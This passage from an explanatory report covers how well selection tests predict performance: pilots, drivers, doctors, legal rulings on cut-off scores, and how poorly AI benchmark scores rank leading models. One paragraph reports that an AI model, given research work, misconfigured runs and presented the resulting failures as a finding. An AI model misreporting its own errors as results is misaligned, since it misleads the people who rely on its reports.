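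In *Predictive validity of pilot selection instruments for remotely piloted aircraft training outcome*, Carretta (2013) followed 139 students through a drone pilot course, which 74.8 percent passed. PCSM scores correlated .480 with passing, and the pilot section of the written test alone correlated .378. With so few students, the 95 percent confidence interval for the PCSM correlation is about .34 to .60, but even the low end is well above AT-SAT's .127. One possible reason is that these students all took the same course, while the controllers trained at facilities of very different difficulty.

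The Air Force had no minimum PCSM score for this course. Carretta calculates that a minimum of 25 would have raised the pass rate to 80.2 percent and excluded 12 of the 35 students who failed. His percentages imply that it would also have excluded about 11 who passed. Whether the minimum would be worthwhile depends on how much a failed student costs and how many other candidates are available.

Monica Martinussen's 1996 meta-analysis, *Psychological Measures as Predictors of Pilot Performance*, also supports combining different kinds of tests for pilots. It found an average correlation with performance of .37 for composites, which usually included both cognitive and coordination tests, and .16 for intelligence tests alone. As in Carretta's study, the outcome was mostly performance in training.

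### Finishing training and avoiding accidents

Training success is a convenient substitute for measuring safety, because every trainee gets a result, usually within a few years, and failures cost money whether or not anyone is hurt. Training success is also somewhat related to safety, since instructors watch trainees handle aircraft or traffic and can remove those they consider dangerous.

Selection decisions restrict the range of ability among the people who go on to work. A test could therefore be very useful for keeping out unsafe applicants and still show hardly any relation to accidents among licensed pilots.

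Accidents are also rare, which lowers the correlation further. If 1 percent of pilots have an accident during a study, a correlation of .31 between test scores and underlying accident risk will show up as only about .08. A study would need well over a thousand pilots to detect that reliably, and many more if the accident rate were lower.

The wartime experiment with unselected trainees largely avoided the first problem, and men with higher scores had fewer accidents. But it covered training in the 1940s, when crashes were far more common, and it can't show how much a test adds to the simulators, checklists and repeated examinations that airline pilots have now.

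Driving offers more data because crashes are common. Brian O'Toole's *Intelligence and Behaviour and Motor Vehicle Accident Mortality* (1990) used the Australian army's test scores for former conscripts. About 147 in every 10,000 men with IQs from 80 to 85 died in vehicle accidents, compared with 92 of those from 85 to 100 and 51 of those from 100 to 115. The rate was no lower above 115. A straight line would be misleading because differences in score mattered only in the lower half of the range. The men also differed in schooling and probably in how much they drank and drove, so intelligence may not explain the whole gap.

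Attention seems to matter for driving too. The *useful field of view* test measures how much a person can take in at a glance amid distractions, much like the attention-control tasks the Navy tried on its trainees. In a 1993 study by Karlene Ball and colleagues, older drivers with badly reduced fields of view were six times as likely to have crashed in the previous five years. Cynthia Owsley, Ball and colleagues followed 294 older drivers for three years and found a smaller ratio of 2.2, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 4.1 (*Visual Processing Impairment and Risk of Motor Vehicle Crash Among Older Adults*, 1998).

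The forward-looking estimate is the relevant one for selection, and it was much lower, as it was for AT-SAT. It still suggests a real difference in risk. But the drivers were aged 55 to 87 and some had serious impairments, so the result is weak evidence about healthy 25-year-olds applying to fly.

### Doctors' examination scores and their patients

Medicine has better evidence on harm than aviation because doctors treat many patients, and a measurable share of those patients die or complain. All the doctors in these studies had graduated from medical school, so the studies compare people whom earlier exams had already heavily selected.

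In *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints to Medical Regulatory Authorities* (2007), Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues followed 3,424 doctors in Ontario and Quebec for up to 12 years. The doctors had taken an examination in which they questioned and examined actors playing patients. The researchers counted only complaints that regulators upheld after an investigation, and 17.1 percent of the doctors had at least one.

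Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication had a 38 percent higher rate of such complaints (confidence interval 18 to 61 percent), or 1.17 more complaints a year per 100 doctors. Communication scores still helped to predict complaints after adjustment for scores on a written test of clinical decisions. However, complaints are an imperfect sign of harm, because a rude doctor may attract more of them than a polite one who misses diagnoses.

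In *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates* (2014), John Norcini and colleagues studied 60,958 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attacks or heart failure, under 2,525 doctors who had trained abroad. After adjusting for severity of illness and for differences between doctors and hospitals, they found that a score one standard deviation higher on the US licensing examination was associated with about 4 percent lower mortality.

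In the 2024 JAMA paper *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes*, Bradley Gray and colleagues studied 6,898 newly trained hospital physicians and 455,120 hospital stays by older Americans. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the certification examination were 8.0 percent less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter (confidence interval 2.7 to 13.0 percent), and 9.3 percent less likely to return to the hospital within a week. Average scores in the two quarters are about 2.5 standard deviations apart, so the effect per standard deviation is close to the one in Pennsylvania.

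About 3.5 percent of patients died within seven days, so an 8 percent reduction is roughly 28 fewer deaths among 10,000 patients. The corresponding correlation between a doctor's score and whether a particular patient survives the week is less than .01. Survival depends mostly on how sick the patient was on arrival, which no examination of the doctor can predict. A large hospital system would have good reason to care about these deaths, even though a correlation this small would look worthless in a validity study.

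Senior doctors had also rated these physicians on medical knowledge and other skills at the end of their training. Those ratings were not significantly associated with patients' deaths or readmissions. A validity study that used the ratings to measure performance could have missed the examination's relation to patient outcomes.

None of these studies assigned patients to doctors at random. This is probably less of a problem for hospital physicians, who mostly treat whoever arrives during their shifts, than for doctors with their own practices. High scorers may also get jobs in better hospitals, with better nurses and equipment, and statistical adjustment can remove only the differences that researchers measured. Even if the doctors account for the whole difference in patient outcomes, the score may partly reflect diligence or general ability rather than the knowledge tested. In that case,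 cramming for the examination would raise a doctor's score without helping patients, and the association might not hold for AI systems that pass medical examinations.

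## When does a score justify a cut-off for a dangerous job?

Patients of doctors with high examination scores are slightly less likely to die, but a licensing board can't set the pass mark from that alone. A higher cut-off admits fewer people who will fail at the job but rejects more who would have succeeded, so the best cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Weighing the two mistakes

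Let p be the chance that a candidate with a given score would fail, F the cost of accepting someone who fails, and M the cost of rejecting someone who would succeed. Accepting the candidate has an expected cost of p × F, and rejecting the candidate has an expected cost of (1 − p) × M. Rejection is cheaper when:

**F / M > (1 − p) / p**

An organization should reject people with a given score only if the harm from one failure, divided by the harm from turning away one person who would have succeeded, is greater than the number of successes per failure at that score. If 10 percent of these people would fail, there are nine successes per failure, so a failure would have to be more than nine times as harmful to justify rejecting them.

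The figures in the Tenth Circuit's *Spurlock v. United Airlines, Inc.* (1972) show how the rule applies. Paul Spurlock, a Black pilot with 204 flight hours, sued United after it rejected him. The airline required 500 hours and a college degree. It showed the court how about 1,300 trainees had done between 1965 and 1967, many of them with fewer than 500 hours. The last column is calculated from those figures.

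| Flight hours | Trainees | Failures | Failure rate | Successes per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 or fewer | 352 | 32 | 9% | 10.0 |
| 201–500 | 128 | 19 | 15% | 5.7 |
| 501–1,000 | 154 | 12 | 8% | 11.8 |
| 1,001–1,500 | 175 | 9 | 5% | 18.4 |
| 1,501–5,000 | 494 | 10 | 2% | 48.4 |

As a group, trainees with 500 hours or fewer had 8.4 successes per failure. A 500-hour minimum is therefore the cheapest choice only if a failed trainee costs between 8.4 and 11.8 times as much as turning away a capable one. If the ratio is lower, United should have had no minimum, and if it is higher, United should have required at least 1,000 hours.

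In *Flight Crew Selection at United Airlines*, Traub, a United captain, estimated that choosing the wrong pilot could cost more than $250,000 in training over a 30-year career. If a failed trainee cost that much, the 500-hour rule would be cheapest when turning away a capable applicant cost between about $21,000 and $30,000.

The court called 500 hours a reasonable minimum, but the figures support 1,000 about as well. The least experienced trainees also failed less often than those with 201 to 500 hours. That could be chance, or United may have accepted beginners only when they were strong in other ways.

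A weaker test calls for a more extreme cut-off. Suppose the navy has 1,000 applicants for 200 diving places, and accepting a diver who fails is three times as bad as rejecting one who would have succeeded. It should then reject anyone with more than a 25 percent chance of failing. If half of all applicants would succeed and the test has a validity of .51, the cut-off is 117. Only 128 applicants qualify, so the navy should leave 72 places empty. With a validity of .31, the cut-off rises to 131 and only 19 qualify, because a high score on a less valid test is weaker evidence that an applicant will succeed.

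### A one-in-a-thousand disaster

A table like United's is of little use for disasters, because most score bands would contain none. In a hypothetical applicant pool, 1 candidate in 1,000 would one day fail catastrophically, for instance by directing two airliners into each other. The underlying tendency to fail follows a bell curve, and these candidates are the top 0.1 percent, at least 3.09 standard deviations above average. A safety test correlates -.30 with this tendency, so higher scores mean lower risk.

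Of 100,000 candidates, 100 would cause a disaster. If the organization selects the half with the better scores, it takes only about 15 of those 100, and the rate falls from 1 in 1,000 among all candidates to about 0.3 in 1,000 among those selected. A weak correlation can lower the rate this much because the 100 are so extreme. Their tendency to cause a disaster averages 3.37 standard deviations above the mean, so with a correlation of .30, their test scores average about one standard deviation (.30 × 3.37) below the mean.

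Of the 50,000 people rejected, about 85 would have caused a disaster and 49,915 would not. If the organization has only 50,000 places, it must turn away half the candidates whatever method it uses, and the test is much better than a lottery, which would admit about 50 people who would cause a disaster. If it has room for everyone, using the test means rejecting almost 600 harmless people for each disaster prevented.

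Someone with exactly the average score has about a 0.6 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. Under the cost rule, a cut-off at that score therefore makes sense only if a disaster is at least roughly 1,700 times as bad as rejecting a harmless candidate. A midair collision could easily be that bad.

A validity study would probably miss this benefit. The correlation between the score and the event itself is the original correlation times the height of the bell curve at 3.09, divided by the standard deviation of a yes-or-no event this rare:

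.30 × .00337 / √(.001 × .999) = .03

To detect a correlation that small, the organization would have to let roughly 7,700 people do the job, and about eight of them would cause a disaster.

The evidence for the .30 would therefore have to come from something more common, such as near misses or minor errors, and the calculation assumes that the relation continues into the extreme tail. It might not, since a pilot who intends to crash, for example, may test very well. If the 100 dangerous people were a separate group whose scores were distributed like everyone else's, the correlation among the other 99,900 could still be .30, but the cut-off would admit 50 of the 100 and the rate would stay at 1 in 1,000. If 70 of them scored above average, the cut-off would raise the rate to 1.4 in 1,000.

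The benefit also depends on the correlation among actual applicants. At .10, the rate falls only to about 0.7 in 1,000. The test has to predict this kind of failure, not just slow or untidy work, and keep doing so after applicants learn which answers score well. It also adds little if simulator checks would remove the same people before they did any harm.

### How organizations set cut-offs

Examination boards often set cut-offs with the *Angoff method*, which the psychologist William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of experts pictures a candidate who is only just good enough, and each expert estimates this candidate's chance of answering each question correctly. Each expert's estimates add up to the score they expect the candidate to get, and the average of these totals becomes the cut-off. If three diving instructors' estimates for a 40-question test add up to 26, 29 and 32, the cut-off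 is 29.

The method makes experts examine the test's questions, but the instructors in this example clearly disagree about what "good enough" means. Their average also doesn't show whether people who score 29 have fewer accidents than people who score 25.

With an *expected-performance table*, like the one for United's trainees, an organization bases the cut-off on results. It decides what success rate it can accept and finds the corresponding score in the table. Range restriction is a problem here too, because if a cut-off is already in use, there are no results for people who scored below it.

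For physical work, an employer can try to measure the minimum the job demands. Philadelphia's transit authority, SEPTA, tried to do this for its police, according to the Third Circuit's opinion in *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999). It hired an exercise physiologist, Paul Davis, who rode with officers for about 20 hours and asked 20 experienced ones how fit they needed to be. They thought it reasonable to run a mile in full gear in 11.78 minutes. That takes an aerobic capacity of about 33.5 milliliters of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute, according to a Justice Department brief on the expert-witness site JurisPro.

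Davis rejected the officers' figure because he thought anyone could meet it. He first favored a capacity of 50, but decided this would exclude too many women and settled on 42.5, which required running 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. About 60 percent of male applicants and 12 percent of female applicants passed.

### Why "more is better" does not fix a threshold

SEPTA's experts later found that fitter officers made more arrests. One of them testified that any cut-off was justifiable because performance rose in a straight line with fitness. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, replied that a finding of "more is better" has no bearing on where the minimum lies.

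The court's reasoning is statistically sound. If expected performance rises in a straight line with the score, raising the cut-off from 33 to 34 improves it exactly as much as raising the cut-off from 43 to 44. The line therefore can't show which score makes an officer good enough. The threshold has to be based on something else, such as the consequences of hiring an unsuitable candidate or rejecting a suitable one, a known demand of the job, or the number of places.

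In *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (2002), the Third Circuit upheld a 12-minute run requirement after a second hearing. In one study of officers, those who passed the run met 12 job standards 70 to 90 percent of the time, while those who failed met them 5 to 20 percent of the time. The majority took "minimum qualifications" to mean those that make someone likely to be able to do the job, and said the public should not have to engage in "high-stakes gambling."

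With odds that poor, rejecting the average person who failed the run would be sensible even if a bad hire did little harm. But these figures are averages for everyone who passed and everyone who failed. They do not show how people close to the cut-off would perform, such as someone who finishes in 12 minutes and 10 seconds, and we need to know that to decide where to set it.

The dissenting judge asked where the line belonged between 5 to 20 percent and 100 percent. He noted that officers with a capacity below 37 had averaged 13.6 arrests, compared with 13.9 for those at 48 or above. Because of a clerical error, SEPTA had also hired one woman who failed the run, and she became a decorated officer and a defensive tactics instructor. He admitted that one officer proves little. His best argument was that applicants ran up to two and a half years before they started work, and SEPTA did not test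 them again before they went on patrol.

### What US law requires

These cases arose under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in employment. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that Title VII also covers *disparate impact*, which occurs when a neutral rule excludes a larger share of one group than of another. A rejected applicant must first show such an effect. The employer must then show that the rule is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity." If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

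The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, explain how to validate a test that has a disparate impact. Their text in the Code of Federal Regulations says that cut-offs should normally be reasonable and consistent with "normal expectations of acceptable proficiency" in the workforce. Ranking applicants needs stronger evidence if it excludes more of a group than a pass mark would. The version published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2000) also addresses higher cut-offs for ranked applicants when those below the cut-off would have almost no chance of a job anyway.

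The Guidelines do not require validation when a test has no disparate impact, so an employer could use a worthless safety test without violating them as long as the test excluded every group at the same rate. The 2014 *Standards* ask for a documented rationale for any cut-off, and say that the pass mark for a professional license should depend on what the work requires, not on how many people ought to pass.

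Courts have disagreed about whether a job's danger changes the employer's burden of proof. In Spurlock's case, the Tenth Circuit said that the burden is lighter when hiring an unqualified person would put many lives at risk. The Third Circuit declined to follow it and said that its own standard already took public safety into account. The cost rule partly supports the Tenth Circuit's view, since greater harm justifies a higher cut-off. But danger does not make a test more accurate, and a lighter burden could let an employer keep a useless test for a job in which hiring errors do the most harm.

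Employers sometimes fail to meet even the basic requirement for a cut-off. When the Justice Department sued Erie, Pennsylvania, over its police agility test, the U.S. District Court (2005) found that the city had shown neither that the push-ups and sit-ups predicted performance nor that the pass mark matched the minimum the job required.

An employer can also break the law by throwing out test results, as the Supreme Court ruled in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In New Haven, Connecticut, 118 firefighters took promotion exams in which the written part counted for 60 percent and the oral part for 40, as the union contract required. Of the 77 candidates for lieutenant, 25 White, 6 Black and 3 Hispanic firefighters passed. Only the ten highest scorers were eligible for the eight open posts. All ten were White, and the city threw out the results.

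The Court ruled 5 to 4 that this was racial discrimination, because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would lose a disparate-impact case. It relied on the care that went into the exams. Their designers had interviewed officers, ridden with them and drawn the questions from firefighting manuals. That is evidence that the questions fit the job, but not that higher scorers lead better at fires. The city also had not shown that the 60/40 weighting was arbitrary. Frank Ricci, one of the firefighters, had told the city that "when your life's on the line, second best may not be good enough," as an argument for ranking candidates by score.

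Congress sets both a minimum score and a quota for military enlistment. Under the U.S. Code's *Limitation on enlistment and induction of persons* (2024), people who score from the 10th percentile to just below the 31st on the AFQT may make up no more than 4 percent of a service's new recruits in a year. The same section lets the Secretary of Defense raise this limit to 20 percent at a service's request. People without a high school diploma must reach the 31st percentile, but the Code forbids a service that needs recruits from rejecting someone solely for lacking a diploma.

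A quota limits how much a service depends on low scorers without treating all of them as unfit, but it does not show that 31 is the right cut-off. Carlos Ruiz, the Marine Corps' senior enlisted leader, said in 2026 that the enlistment test score is not the only indicator of success (Seck, 2026, *Move over, ASVAB?*).

### Changes since April 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the federal government to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC then told its staff to close most pending complaints that alleged only disparate impact (Mondaq, *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*), but applicants can still sue on their own.

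The Justice Department went further in June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) called the Guidelines' validation rules unlawful. It treats aptitude tests as presumptively job-related and would hold employers liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job. It argues that costly validation, with 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion study alone, pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits.

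SEPTA's run would almost certainly pass that test without any study of where the minimum lies. The Department of Justice sued SEPTA over its fitness test in 1997, and its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* later opposed Supreme Court review of the minimum-qualifications rule.

The opinion states the executive branch's position and does not bind courts. By October 2026, two other agencies had removed the Guidelines from their regulations or were about to, and the EEOC had sent the White House, for review, a final rule rescinding the interpretive parts of its version. The EEOC expected the rule to take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026).

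Title VII itself has not changed. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that rescission would remove the protection employers get from following the Guidelines while leaving them open to private lawsuits. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warns that the opinion does not give employers permission to stop monitoring tests for unintended bias.

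The Federalist Society's *The U.S. Department of Education and Two Court Decisions Probe the Limits* objects that the 1999 SEPTA ruling kept employers from using tests to find the best candidates rather than merely adequate ones. This is a fair complaint about ranking, since better scores do predict better work, but it is a weaker defense of SEPTA's run, which treated everyone who finished within 12 minutes alike.

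Employers must also justify such rules under Canadian law. The Court of Appeal's *Air Canada v. Carson* (1985) concerned the airline's policy of not hiring pilots over 27. A review tribunal had found that the policy was not a genuine requirement of the job. In its inquiry into the policy, the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal said that it must balance the public's interest against the older applicant's when a job affects other people's safety. A cut-off score raises the same problem as an age limit, because the employer has to show how the cut-off relates to the risk it is meant to reduce.

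### Who bears the risk?

Under the expected-cost rule, the cut-off depends on whose losses are included. An airline with many applicants loses almost nothing by rejecting a capable pilot, because it can hire the next one, but the pilot may lose a career. If the airline counts only its own losses, it will set the cut-off higher than if it also counted the pilot's. It may set the cut-off too low if passengers or their families bear most of the losses from a crash.

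Passengers have a strong claim to protection because they cannot judge the pilot and have little say in who flies the plane. This justifies a cut-off that rejects some applicants who would probably have been safe. But an empty post can be dangerous too. If a strict cut-off leaves a control tower short of staff, tired controllers handle more traffic, so the fair comparison is between the rejected applicant and whoever would do the work instead.

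The person selected may also be in danger. A volunteer can accept a risk to himself if someone tells him honestly what his score implies, and turning him away for his own good can be paternalistic. This argument for accepting him is much weaker for men who faced the draft, as many did during Project 100,000. It also does not apply to a diver whose partner depends on him.

Rejected candidates can object that they were rejected for what other people with the same score might do. In the disaster example, the objection is correct for more than 99.8 percent of them. The usual reply is that nobody has a right to a particular job and that the organization cannot tell who the dangerous few are. This reply is stronger when places are scarce, because someone must be turned away, and when capable people can find similar work elsewhere. It is weaker if most of the mistakes affect one group, or if every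 employer uses the same test, because the same people are then rejected every time.

An organization can reduce the unfairness by letting applicants train and retake the test, or by giving those who score near the cut-off a different assessment. Nearly all the women who trained for SEPTA's run eventually passed it. Employers have little reason to offer a second assessment unless they face legal pressure or a shortage of recruits, because it costs money and rejecting a capable applicant may cost them nothing.

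## Does one benchmark score show how an AI system will perform at work?

A company that wants an AI system to process insurance claims can choose among dozens of models and will usually start with their benchmark scores. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. In the terms used for human applicants, the benchmark score is the predictor and the quality of the claims work is the criterion.

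Benchmarks began as a way to compare research methods. In the late 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, started giving researchers the same problems and testing their programs on data the researchers had not seen. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) recounts this history and applies Kane's approach to benchmarking, in which each step from score to conclusion needs its own support. A model's score is a good estimate of how it would do on more questions of the same kind if the test questions are a large random sample that the model has never seen. A conclusion about a different kind of task, such as processing claims, needs further evidence.

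### How Epoch AI merges benchmarks into one index

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index used 41 benchmarks in June 2026. Epoch estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty at the same time, using *item response theory*, which test makers developed to compare students who sat different exams. A plain average would not work because different models have been tested on different benchmarks, and a model could look weak just because its benchmarks were hard.

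Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation:

**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α (C − D)))**

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model should score 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are .21 and .08. A model with an index value of 150 has a C − D of 4.6, so its expected score is 72 percent on ARC-AGI and 59 percent on WeirdML.

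Epoch finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. It then sets the scale so that two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, score 130 and 150. It leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10 and 90 percent, because scores near 0 or 100 carry little information. Epoch gives a 90 percent interval for every index value except those of the two anchor models.

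Benchmarks become less useful for comparing models as the models improve. By the equation, a model at 165 should score about 83 percent on WeirdML and 98 percent on ARC-AGI, while a model at 170 should score about 88 and 99 percent. Most of the evidence about which of the two is better has to come from harder benchmarks.

The index is compensatory, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at coding can get the same value as one that is good at both. It also has no criterion, meaning a measure of job performance, because Epoch uses only benchmark scores. A benchmark counts for more in the index when its scores rise steeply along the common scale with little noise, whether or not it relates to insurance claims.

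### A general factor across models

Merging benchmarks makes sense because models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzes the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks and finds that one factor accounts for 75 percent of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also finds a single factor, using 19 models and five benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and coding. General mental ability is the corresponding factor in people's test scores.

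The number of factors found depends on the tasks and the models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a 2023 study of 29 models by Ryan Burnell and colleagues that found three related factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting text). A later study found a general factor and a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) splits the broad factors further, into skills such as understanding long documents. Scores on two benchmarks can also be only weakly related. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a coding benchmark and a hard knowledge benchmark correlated only .04, although some of the paper's correlations are based on as few as five models.

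Models' scores can share a general factor even if no single underlying faculty produces them. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both grow with age. Similarly, newer models are usually trained with more computing power and better methods, which could improve their coding and their medical knowledge separately. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, comprehension correlated .70 with the logarithm of a model's size.

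The factor also doesn't show how well models will perform at work. Psychologists had to study that question separately for people, and they still disagree about the answer.

### Choosing among the leading models

A company usually chooses among the few leading models, whose scores are close together, so range restriction applies. Suppose index values correlate .90 with performance in some job across all models. If the leading models have one fifth of the full spread of index values, the formula for direct restriction, run in reverse, gives a correlation of only .38 among them.

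| Spread of index values, compared with all models | Correlation with job performance | Pairs in which the higher scorer does the job better |
|---|---|---|
| Full spread | .90 | 86% |
| One half | .72 | 76% |
| One fifth | .38 | 62% |
| One tenth | .20 | 56% |

The last column assumes normal distributions and two models picked at random from the group. A company that used the index to choose between two leading models would do only somewhat better than chance, even though the index is an excellent guide to models in general.

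The general factor shrinks in the same way. If it accounts for 75 percent of the variance in benchmark scores across all models, and the spread on it among the leading models is one fifth of the full spread, it accounts for only about 11 percent of the variance among the leading models. This assumes that the differences specific to each benchmark are as large among the leading models as across all models. They may be smaller, especially on benchmarks where every leading model is close to a perfect score.

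The reverse error is to include very weak models in a validity study and apply the result to strong ones. If a benchmark correlates .30 with job performance among leading models, adding enough weak models to make the spread of benchmark scores five times as wide can raise the correlation to .84. Adding weak models can even create a correlation when there is none among the leading models. For example, a study might include ten strong models and ten weak ones, with no relation between benchmark scores and job performance within either group. If the strong group averages four within-group standard deviations higher on both, the correlation across all 20 models is about .80, but the benchmark is still useless for choosing among the strong ones.

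Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* describes this problem in its own data. The median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings of the models is .73. But one benchmark covers models released from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart in age will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from the others. Some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common, which gives a correlation of .73 a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −.43 to .98.

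A correlation that includes weak models is the right one to use for a buyer who might choose one of them, such as a company deciding whether to replace a three-year-old system. It is misleading for a company that has already narrowed its choice to the newest models, in the same way that national norms were misleading for the law school.

### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests. Two benchmarks of the same concept should rank the models in a similar order, and should agree with each other more than with benchmarks of other concepts. The main analysis covers 48 benchmarks. It excludes four on which the models scored too similarly and four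 on which the answer format distorted the rankings.

Scores on reasoning benchmarks correlated with scores on knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with scores on other reasoning benchmarks. A strong general factor would produce this pattern, and the analysis did not remove that factor. A company that picks a model for its high reasoning score may therefore mostly be picking a generally capable model.

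Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Two benchmarks of bias, or two of refusal, often ranked models in nearly unrelated orders and sometimes in reversed ones. Because "bias" may cover several different things, Desai and colleagues do not take this as proof that the tests are bad. Still, a good score on one bias benchmark is weak evidence of how a model would do on another.

Some benchmarks seem to measure the wrong thing. In one question from BBQ, a common test of bias, a man and a woman go to the gym together, and the model must answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons carelessly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that developers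 report when they release a commercial model.

How a benchmark is scored also matters. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a score format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (weights of .28 and .14). Benchmarks on which another AI model grades free-form answers mostly formed their own group. A model that is good at satisfying an AI grader could therefore do well on several tests that seem different, and a company whose customers judge the results would gain less than those tests suggest.

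### Do benchmark scores predict performance on other tasks?

None of this directly shows whether a score predicts anything. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested whether common-sense benchmarks predict performance on other tasks. These benchmarks ask about things people leave unsaid, such as how everyday objects behave or what someone probably intends. The researchers gave four of them to 23 models from six families, then tested the models on eight other tasks that should require common sense. One required the model to work out what a person with a false belief would think. Others involved sarcasm, indirect requests and the order of events in a conversation.

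Of the eight tasks, the benchmarks consistently predicted performance only on the one about false beliefs and one about whether a sequence of physical events makes sense. Scores on the WinoGrande benchmark correlated .88 with scores on the false-belief task. For four other tasks, no positive correlation remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Some correlations with the task of recognizing what a speaker implies were significantly negative.

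The benchmark scores were a poor guide to picking a model. On average, the top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a task had at most about one model in common. A model's benchmark rank differed from its task rank by an average of six places. Two random orderings of 23 models would differ by an average of 7.7 places, so the benchmark rankings were only modestly better than chance.

Gevers and Daelemans also asked whether common sense added anything beyond general capability. They controlled for each model's size, family, and scores on grammar, mathematics and science benchmarks. No correlation remained significant, though 23 models are too few to detect a moderate effect.

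A buyer may not care whether a score predicts well because of common sense or general capability. A better test for them is whether the scores help predict the results of an unfamiliar family of models. Gevers and Daelemans fitted an equation to five model families and used it to predict the results of the sixth, repeating this for each family. For the physical task, adding the commonsense scores raised the share of variance explained from 4 to 45 percent. For the false-belief task, adding them took the equation from doing worse than guessing the average to explaining 48 percent of the variance. The improvement was smaller for a third task, about what a sentence takes for granted. None of the scores helped predict results on sarcasm or recognizing emotions.

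The sample included some old and very weak models, which should have raised the correlations, so the failures to correlate are stronger evidence than they would be among similar models. But some of the tasks were short, and that alone would lower any correlation. The one on emotions had only 31 questions, so a model that would get 60 percent right in the long run could easily score 50 or 70 percent by chance.

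The study also tested repaired versions of the benchmarks, with ambiguous questions removed or reworded. Most ranked the models in much the same order as the originals and predicted no better. The reworded WinoGrande changed the ranking, but its correlation with the false-belief task was only .35.

### Equal on the index, unequal at work

All eight tasks in that study were themselves multiple-choice tests. Epoch AI has tried something much closer to a job, giving models its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, analyzing data and planning research projects. Graders check the results against a list of requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. A score of 100 percent means Epoch would be willing to hand the task over to the model.

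*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, and presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. An employee who made that mistake would have produced a misleading report, even if they had met most of the requirements.

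The average also slightly understates progress because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. For example, it dropped a simple chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to do it acceptably most of the time.

Newer versions of both models followed within weeks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six models compared met Epoch's standard for employees on any task.

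A gap like this is unsurprising if the index is only weakly related to job performance among leading models. At a correlation of .38, the spread in job performance among models with the same index score would still be 92 percent of the spread among leading models in general. But a comparison of two models can't establish how well the index predicts job performance. Epoch used a few tasks from one unusual workplace, and a different set might have produced a smaller gap.

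A different set of benchmarks might have reversed the order. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The company also reported that Astra passed more than twice as many legal assignments as Fable on another benchmark. OpenAI chose which results to publish, and its Agents' Last Exam scores cover 122 tasks for Astra but 113 for Fable. Still, a law firm and a research group could both be right to choose different models, and the index would not help either decide.

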